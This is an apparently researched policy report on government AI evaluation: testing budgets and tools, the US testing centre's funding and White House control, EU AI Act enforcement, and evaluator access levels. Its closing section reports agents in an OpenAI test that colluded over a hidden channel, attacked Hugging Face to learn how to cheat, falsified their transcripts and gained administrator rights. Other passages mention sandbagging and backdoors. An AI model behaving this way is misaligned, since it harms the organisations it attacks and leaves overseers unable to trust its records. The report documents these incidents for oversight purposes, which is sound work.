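Governments cannot easily compare their findings if each tests models differently. An institute testing with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could report that the best models handle two-hour hacking tasks, while another using 50 million tokens could report 14-hour tasks, even if both did the work correctly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to prevent this. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, have run joint tests, including the 2025 exercise on AI agents in which Kenya took part. In July 2026 AISI reported on a meeting in Seoul where members continued to set out best practice and list unresolved questions. The British and American testing bodies also jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

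McFadyen and colleagues propose rules such a network could adopt. Testers would report scores across a range of budgets, describe how many answers a model could submit and what feedback it received, and compare old and new models at the same budgets. The institute is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

That would be more useful than ASB 018, which let forensic laboratories choose the number of test samples without justifying it. A standard could require testers to keep raising the budget until a tenfold increase raised the score by less than one percentage point, or to state that the score was only a lower limit. An outsider could check whether they had complied. The network cannot enforce such a rule, but a government could write it into auditors' contracts and the laws that govern them.

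### Can AI do the auditing?

The institute automates much of the routine work of testing with Inspect, an open-source program that gives tasks to models, runs them in controlled environments and records their scores. Other governments and companies can use it too, which saves them from building their own and makes tests easier to repeat. If AI systems keep improving, they might design the tests and analyse the results themselves.

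Transect, which the institute released in 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did, find the parts that deserve close attention and check their interpretation against the original record. This could greatly reduce the 11 weeks in the earlier example. A person still has to decide whether an action was cheating, a clever solution or a fault in the test.

The institute has also automated the decision to stop testing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program, optstop, that repeatedly calculates the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It stops a set of runs when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, the program requires more evidence, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs without affecting the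 estimated scores.

Savings on that scale are unlikely for a test like Zero Energy, which has few runs. Stopping after five successes would have saved about $1,200, but the results would have supported a success rate of at least 55 percent, instead of at least 78 percent. The program is more useful for large sets of tasks, where it can move tokens from settled questions to uncertain ones.

AI is much less reliable when the work requires judgement. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It marks the results by the standard it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability, met that standard. The models also tended to prefer their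 own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in an auditor.

METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models are thus weakest at designing tests, which is where the institute most needs help.

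This could change quickly. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent the following month. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large improvement in a few weeks. Models could also help evaluators without replacing them. They could build parts of a simulated network under supervision, or attack a new network before the official test to look for setup errors. In July the institute used frontier models in a similar way, to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

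A more skilled model might still not be a trustworthy marker. McFadyen and colleagues used an OpenAI model to mark the answers of OpenAI and Anthropic models on two benchmarks. That is probably safe when the marker has a correct answer or a detailed marking scheme to follow. Letting a company's model judge whether the company's next model had cheated would be riskier. An institute could check such a marker as Houston checks its analysts, by mixing in records that experts have already judged and counting how often its verdicts differ from theirs. Experts would have to prepare new records regularly, since models and their ways of cheating change.

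## The US government's AI testing centre

The American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute is a small centre inside NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It also tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, it has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and its officials had recently begun answering informally to the White House.

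The centre has had three names. It began in 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's guidelines on testing and transparency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. Its focus shifted towards national-security risks and foreign models.

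On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the centre its third name, changing CAISI to CAISSI. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre runs unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, compares American models with foreign ones, looks for hidden backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so it has to both examine companies' products and defend the same companies' interests.

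### Duties and money

Much of the centre's workload comes from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorts the plan's tasks into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress, and distributing the findings. The plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so agencies have no legal duty to carry it out.

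Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that carrying out the whole plan would cost up to $84 million a year. In the table below, the costs of the four groups of tasks, the total and the percentages are IFP's published figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

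| Part of the estimate | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Distributing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 |
| Overhead, at 10% of staff costs | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs and overhead | 7.1 |
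| Computing, at 8% of staff costs and overhead | 5.7 |
| Total | 84.0 |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. At that rate, the full version of the centre would employ about 185 people. A budget of $10 million would pay for 28 and leave almost nothing for computing. A reduced version, which could run basic evaluations but do little work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million.

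The $84 million is similar to the British institute's budget, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because IFP used the institute's staffing as a guide. IFP also seems too optimistic in assuming that a finished test will last for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the people who built it for other work. Hacking tests can stop being useful much sooner, as the British institute's Zero Energy network did, so the centre will probably have to keep building new ones.

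The centre has still done a lot with its small budget. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that the centre had less than a third as many staff as the British institute, but that people in Washington rated the centre's technical talent among the best in the city. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

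### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out within days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened on the fourth day. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided on a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Defense Department was then in a dispute with the company, which had refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

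If the Post is right, the government shrank an already small pool of qualified evaluators. A waiting period or a ban on handling a former employer's models would deal with conflicts of interest. Excluding people because the White House dislikes their former employer does not make the centre more independent.

Chris Fall took over instead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. The Commerce Department soon removed the web page describing them without explanation, though The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* says the testing may have continued. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre alongside his main job.

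### The June order and the National Security Agency

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. IFP reports that weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access.

Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, 60 days to devise classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners",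 such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

NIST, the centre's parent, has only a consulting role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, shows that Commerce gained that role only in the final version of the order. The May draft allowed 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14 days.

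The NSA needs to have its tests ready before a model arrives, because thirty days is enough to run a test like Zero Energy but far too short to build one. It knows more than NIST about real attacks and can use secret intelligence in its tests. But the order covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not put a model over the threshold. CISA is also in a poor state to help. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

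The order does not set out what happens if the government and a developer disagree when the 30 days end. Under the order, the developer can release the model anyway, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Semafor reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

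CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over among themselves. More money would not have fixed that, because even excellent testing can have no effect if nobody has to consider the findings.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides who has crossed it, with no outsider in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI companies for funding and already have secure buildings. But they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes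 the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The centre was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

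The centre no longer publishes assessments of American frontier models, the ones most Americans use, so the public can learn from the US government about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not about those of their main competitors. The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

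Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The GLM-5.2 assessment plots models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve about 91 percent. Outside researchers can run the models to check this, but they can't check a classified score or find out whether the testers used a token budget large enough to show what the model can do.

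When the centre does not publish its findings, other testers also lose work they could build on. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told the White House in a letter that open findings help researchers outside government, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted the NSA's part in testing but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

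Developers may also take less care if they know a bad result will stay private. Confidential testing can still lead them to fix problems, as both the British and American bodies have found, but the public then has to rely on the developer to disclose the results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or the companies may have left out its findings.

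There are serious reasons to keep some results secret. Officials worried that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a full report which model to use, which tasks it does best and how the testers got it to perform at its best. If the test questions leaked, developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores would be less reliable. A test that uses intelligence about foreign hackers could also reveal what the NSA knows.

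These are good reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods and some scores, or to delay a report until a developer has fixed a flaw, but not to withhold everything. The British institute published detailed results from Zero Energy without giving instructions for breaking into a network. CAISI could at least publish which models it has tested, for which risks, with what access and budget, and whether the developer fixed what it found.

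### Answering to the White House

Reuters reported on 12 October, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

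Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Supporters think that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, given how little the centre's tests counted in June. A White House official also attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November its allocation was still $10 million.

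The British institute is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But the institute publishes its main results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers do. At CAISSI, the officials who supervise the testers can also keep the results secret, and one of them helped to order the halt. Even if these officials never alter a finding, nobody outside can confirm that. Crime laboratories under police control raise the same worry, but defendants can usually see the report and challenge it in court.

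An informal arrangement makes this worse because it leaves unclear who is responsible. If the centre cleared a dangerous model, Congress could question NIST's director, who formally runs the centre, and learn that someone else had made the decision.

### Bills in Congress

No law sets out the centre's present duties, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write its role into law and authorise $20 million a year. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. AIP's *The Week of Aug 31, 2026* (2026) reported at the end of August that Congress had not yet settled the budget for the fiscal year starting in October.

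Obernolte thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, supported an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also drafted the broader Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, take the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which is why most Democrats do not support it.

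Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Lofgren's support suggests that a Democratic Congress could also back a larger budget, but the president would still have to sign the law. The bill's $20 million would pay for more tests but would not prevent another halt. A law could protect the centre's independence more directly by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation, with a written reason for anything it leaves out.

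IFP also backs a bill to create a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation might pay for fellowships that NIST's ordinary budget can't cover. If AI developers were large donors, though, they would be helping to fund the people who test their models.

### Outside partners and other federal testers

The centre has used outside partners to stretch its budget. In February 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it agreed to design tests with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Developers could have Scale run the tests and could decide whether to share the results with the government. Four months later Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale. A public body that relies on a private company to build tests therefore has to keep checking who owns that company.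 The centre has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying private data and models without their owners having to hand them over.

Other parts of the government test AI for narrower purposes. NIST is starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed. Developers normally cannot see the data used in such tests, so they cannot train their systems on the answers. The centre also helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models for USAi, a platform where government employees can use them. Those tests could improve what agencies buy, but they do not replace examining a frontier model before release.

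The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, so the White House cannot order it to stop publishing. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers an agency's management, data, system performance and monitoring. The office does not test frontier models, but Congress could ask it to examine a sample of CAISI's unpublished evaluations, with cleared staff where necessary, and report whether the methods were sound and whether anyone had changed the findings.

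## AI Act enforcement across the European Union's member states

The British and American testing bodies can examine a new model before release only if its developer agrees. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand access to the most advanced models and fine developers who refuse. This power comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, but the Commission enforces only part of the Act, and the 27 member states are responsible for enforcing the rest. In June 2026, two-thirds of them had still not finished setting up the authorities they need.

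### Who enforces what

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for AI systems, the finished products that people use. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, while a program that uses it to rank job applicants is a system. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, which it does through its AI Office.

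National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, checking them after they go on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections, and impose penalties.

Some high-risk products also need approval from a notified body before they are sold. A notified body is a private or public assessor that a member state has designated. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, this requirement applies in some circumstances to biometric systems, such as face recognition. It also applies to AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own products, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine a product such as a hiring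 tool.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, expanded the AI Office's role. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT meets both criteria. National authorities therefore no longer have to supervise some of the most widely used chatbots, but the AI Office must do so with few technical staff.

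### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office can now require a developer to hand over information, give access to a model for evaluation or reduce a risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a cautious approach, in which the office first discusses problems with developers in "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those fail.

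The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers whose models pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, received additional questions. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), but they have since replaced many of those models.

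Before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Forkast, a news site, put the total at roughly 165 in August. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the office's AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit at 36. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

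Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has recommended that the EU AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as in its present safety unit, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that the office should meanwhile concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible given its staff, but other developers would receive less scrutiny.

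A small staff also makes it hard to check what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from Pour Demain and others, who object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which could help until the office has enough staff.

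### Access for outside evaluators

Developers can show that they meet the rules on general-purpose models by following a Code of Practice, which most developers of the most advanced models have signed. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The Code allows for three standards of access ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative") but does not specify what an evaluator should receive under each.

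*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to match these standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, and how well its safeguards work | At least 20 working days |
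| 2: state of the art | Train it further on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible words | Its settings in use and how the developer tested it | At least 20 working days |
| 3: more innovative | Inspect and change its internal calculations | A breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and level 2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. They suggest level 3 for very large advances, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

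Rare behaviour shows why the extra access at level 2 helps. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a dangerous answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, by the calculation used for Houston's blind tests. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities could calculate the figure directly. But that figure covers only one exact wording. The model might give the same dangerous advice in thousands of other ways, so evaluators would still need to sample its answers.

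At level 3, evaluators could look for behaviour that a model hides under questioning, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators receiving this access to a closed commercial model, so the evidence for its value comes from models that anyone can download. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier suggest that deeper access is most useful when a developer is cheating.

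Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and evaluators with access to its internal calculations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. They could also misuse a version without safeguards, or carry one company's secrets to another. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do. Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is already practical with such precautions. They rely on public information about current practice, and developers, who would be harmed by a leak, may disagree.

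The Code differs most obviously from past practice in how much time it gives evaluators. It treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer evaluations may delay a release, and the developer may change the model before testing ends, in which case evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public receives.

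More time and deeper access can partly make up for each other. For example, an evaluator with only a week can use token probabilities to get precise results from fewer attempts. But no amount of extra time or information can replace internal access if a model contains a well-hidden backdoor, an instruction that changes the model's behaviour when the model receives a secret signal.

### Which countries have an authority

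Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. The Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both authorities on 17 June: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had neither authority.

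The table shows how much the arrangements differ. Germany's date comes from Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and the rest from the Future of Life Institute.

| Country | Main arrangement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The digital government agency coordinates, with two other authorities | Law in force on the day of the deadline |
| Italy | The cybersecurity agency supervises the market | Law in force in October 2025 |
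| Finland | Existing regulators divide the work, including those for energy and medicines | Law in force in January 2026 |
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, has the main role | Law in force on 29 July 2026 |
| Poland | A new commission on AI | Bill passed by the lower house in June 2026 |
| Netherlands | Ten existing regulators divide the work | Draft law in April 2026 |
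| Austria | An advice desk, but no authority yet | No appointment by June 2026 |

Spain started early, creating a specialised AI agency in 2023, but in June 2026 its law to designate a notifying authority was still a draft.

The number of authorities is also a poor measure of capacity. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, while the law firm CMS gives a total almost fifty times as high in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. CMS probably includes many existing product safety bodies that have no special knowledge of AI.

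About two-thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz studied divide enforcement among existing regulators. A medicines agency understands how hospitals use software, but it may not have anyone who can test an AI model. Ireland has assigned enforcement to 15 bodies. If each hired two AI specialists, Ireland would need 30, and some might have little to do. A shared team could be smaller, but it would have to learn about each industry.

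Staffing figures are much scarcer than lists of names. In its bill, published by the Bundestag, the German government estimated that the Federal Network Agency would need 33.2 posts and about €6.2 million a year for its new duties, down from 99.7 posts and about €17 million in an earlier draft. The agency may not get even the smaller team. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors"; Moraht, 2026) reported in August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, even though its duties were growing.

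If Germany, the EU's largest economy, has not funded the posts it says it needs, smaller states may struggle too. But a small country could do well by hiring a few good people early, as the British institute did. The Future of Life Institute's table does not include staff numbers or budgets, so it cannot show which authorities have done this. Their performance may vary even though they have the same duties, as it does among English police forces, whose delays differ widely.

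Notified bodies are even harder to count. Cabas Arráiz lists 28 notifying authorities but not the notified bodies they have designated, whose number would be a better measure of how many products Europe can assess. Germany had no notifying authority under the Act until its law took effect. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that the country's association of testing companies was still calling that July for the designation process to be built up quickly.

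### Why a weak authority matters in other countries

A company that lawfully sells a product in one EU country can sell it in all of them. If a face-recognition system needs a certificate, the developer can choose a notified body in another member state. A certificate from a careless assessor is as valid in Denmark as one from a strict assessor, so developers would have reason to look for a careless one. Every country therefore depends on how well the others supervise their notified bodies.

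Market surveillance is less vulnerable, because any national authority can investigate a product on sale in its own country. The authority must report its measures to the Commission and the other member states, so one good investigation can protect people across the EU. But someone has to notice the problem first, and if only Austrian employers use a faulty hiring tool, an authority in Denmark is unlikely to hear about it.

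Complaints are one way to discover violations of the AI Act, but there must be an authority to receive them. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, have applied since February 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, told the Bundestag that Germany could not enforce the bans effectively because it had no authority to take complaints. Germany remained without one for almost 18 months after the bans began.

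The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that fails to appoint an authority. Making a state fund that authority properly would be harder, because the Act requires "adequate" staff and money without specifying amounts. A government could appoint an existing regulator, add no specialists and argue that it had complied.

National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission and may ask the Scientific Panel for advice. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before August 2026. Its members could help an authority interpret a difficult test, but 60 people advising the AI Office and 27 countries cannot routinely inspect products.

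The Act also provides for shared testing facilities, which could save more work. Many authorities will need to examine the same products, so one laboratory could build a test for all of them to use. This would avoid the duplicated validation work seen in English policing. National authorities would still need enough expertise to decide what to test and to recognise a bad result.

### Late standards and postponed rules

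The Act's high-risk rules require companies to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee their systems. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into specific steps, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The standards were not ready in time, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the standards first.

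Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation took effect six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

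The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start of the rules to the readiness of standards and of the bodies that assess products, with a final deadline. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the rules will now start even if the standards or assessors are not ready.

There is a good case that the postponement better matched the rules' start date to when regulators and companies would be ready. If the rules had started on time, the German authority would have received its legal powers only four days earlier. Companies would have spent money on compliance without knowing what would satisfy an inspector, and inspectors in different countries might have disagreed. The weaknesses of ASB 018, the DNA software standard, also suggest that careful drafting is worth some delay.

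During the postponement, employers can keep using AI hiring tools for another 16 months before the Act's high-risk rules protect applicants, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Missing standards were therefore only part of the reason for the delay.

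The argument about capacity justifies waiting for standards better than it excuses delays in appointing authorities. A government can appoint an authority, hire specialists and take complaints before the standards are finished. The bans and the rules on labelling AI-generated content already apply, so the authority has work to do now. The deadline for appointing authorities was also a year before the main high-risk rules were originally due. A state that starts hiring in December 2026 has about a year to recruit and train staff before those rules take effect.

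## Two AI incidents of July 2026 and who investigated them

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two tests of their hacking ability, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither the United States nor Britain had a public body whose job was to find the causes of such incidents. OpenAI brought in METR, the non-profit that tracks how long a task AI models can complete. AISI investigated itself and asked METR for an independent review.

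### The inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its test separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records.

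Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits, rather than the two days they had planned. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It published its findings on 26 August.

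OpenAI set the period of study as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. METR's answer suggests that it had. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

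The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for records. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps reconstruct an attack but is a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it, because it leaves them out. METR pointed out that the records were incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel.

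To find out what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Even if they had found all 100 senders, the calculation used for Houston's blind tests shows that agents missing from the data could still have written up to 3 percent of the roughly 63,000 messages, or about 1,900. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the channel.

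### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, or about 7 percent, contained entries the agents had falsified. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check their transcripts, and were looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. The true number is probably higher, because the AI programs that searched for falsified entries missed some that the investigators found in other ways.

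METR cannot rule out subtler falsification. It argues that agents capable of erasing all trace of their tampering would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and it found none. That inference is reasonable for agents that were still developing the technique, but it would be less reassuring for a later model that could already erase its traces.

The copied messages may be incomplete, because agents could have deleted some before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, which would have made deleting them fairly easy. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents did so, partly because they had little reason to.

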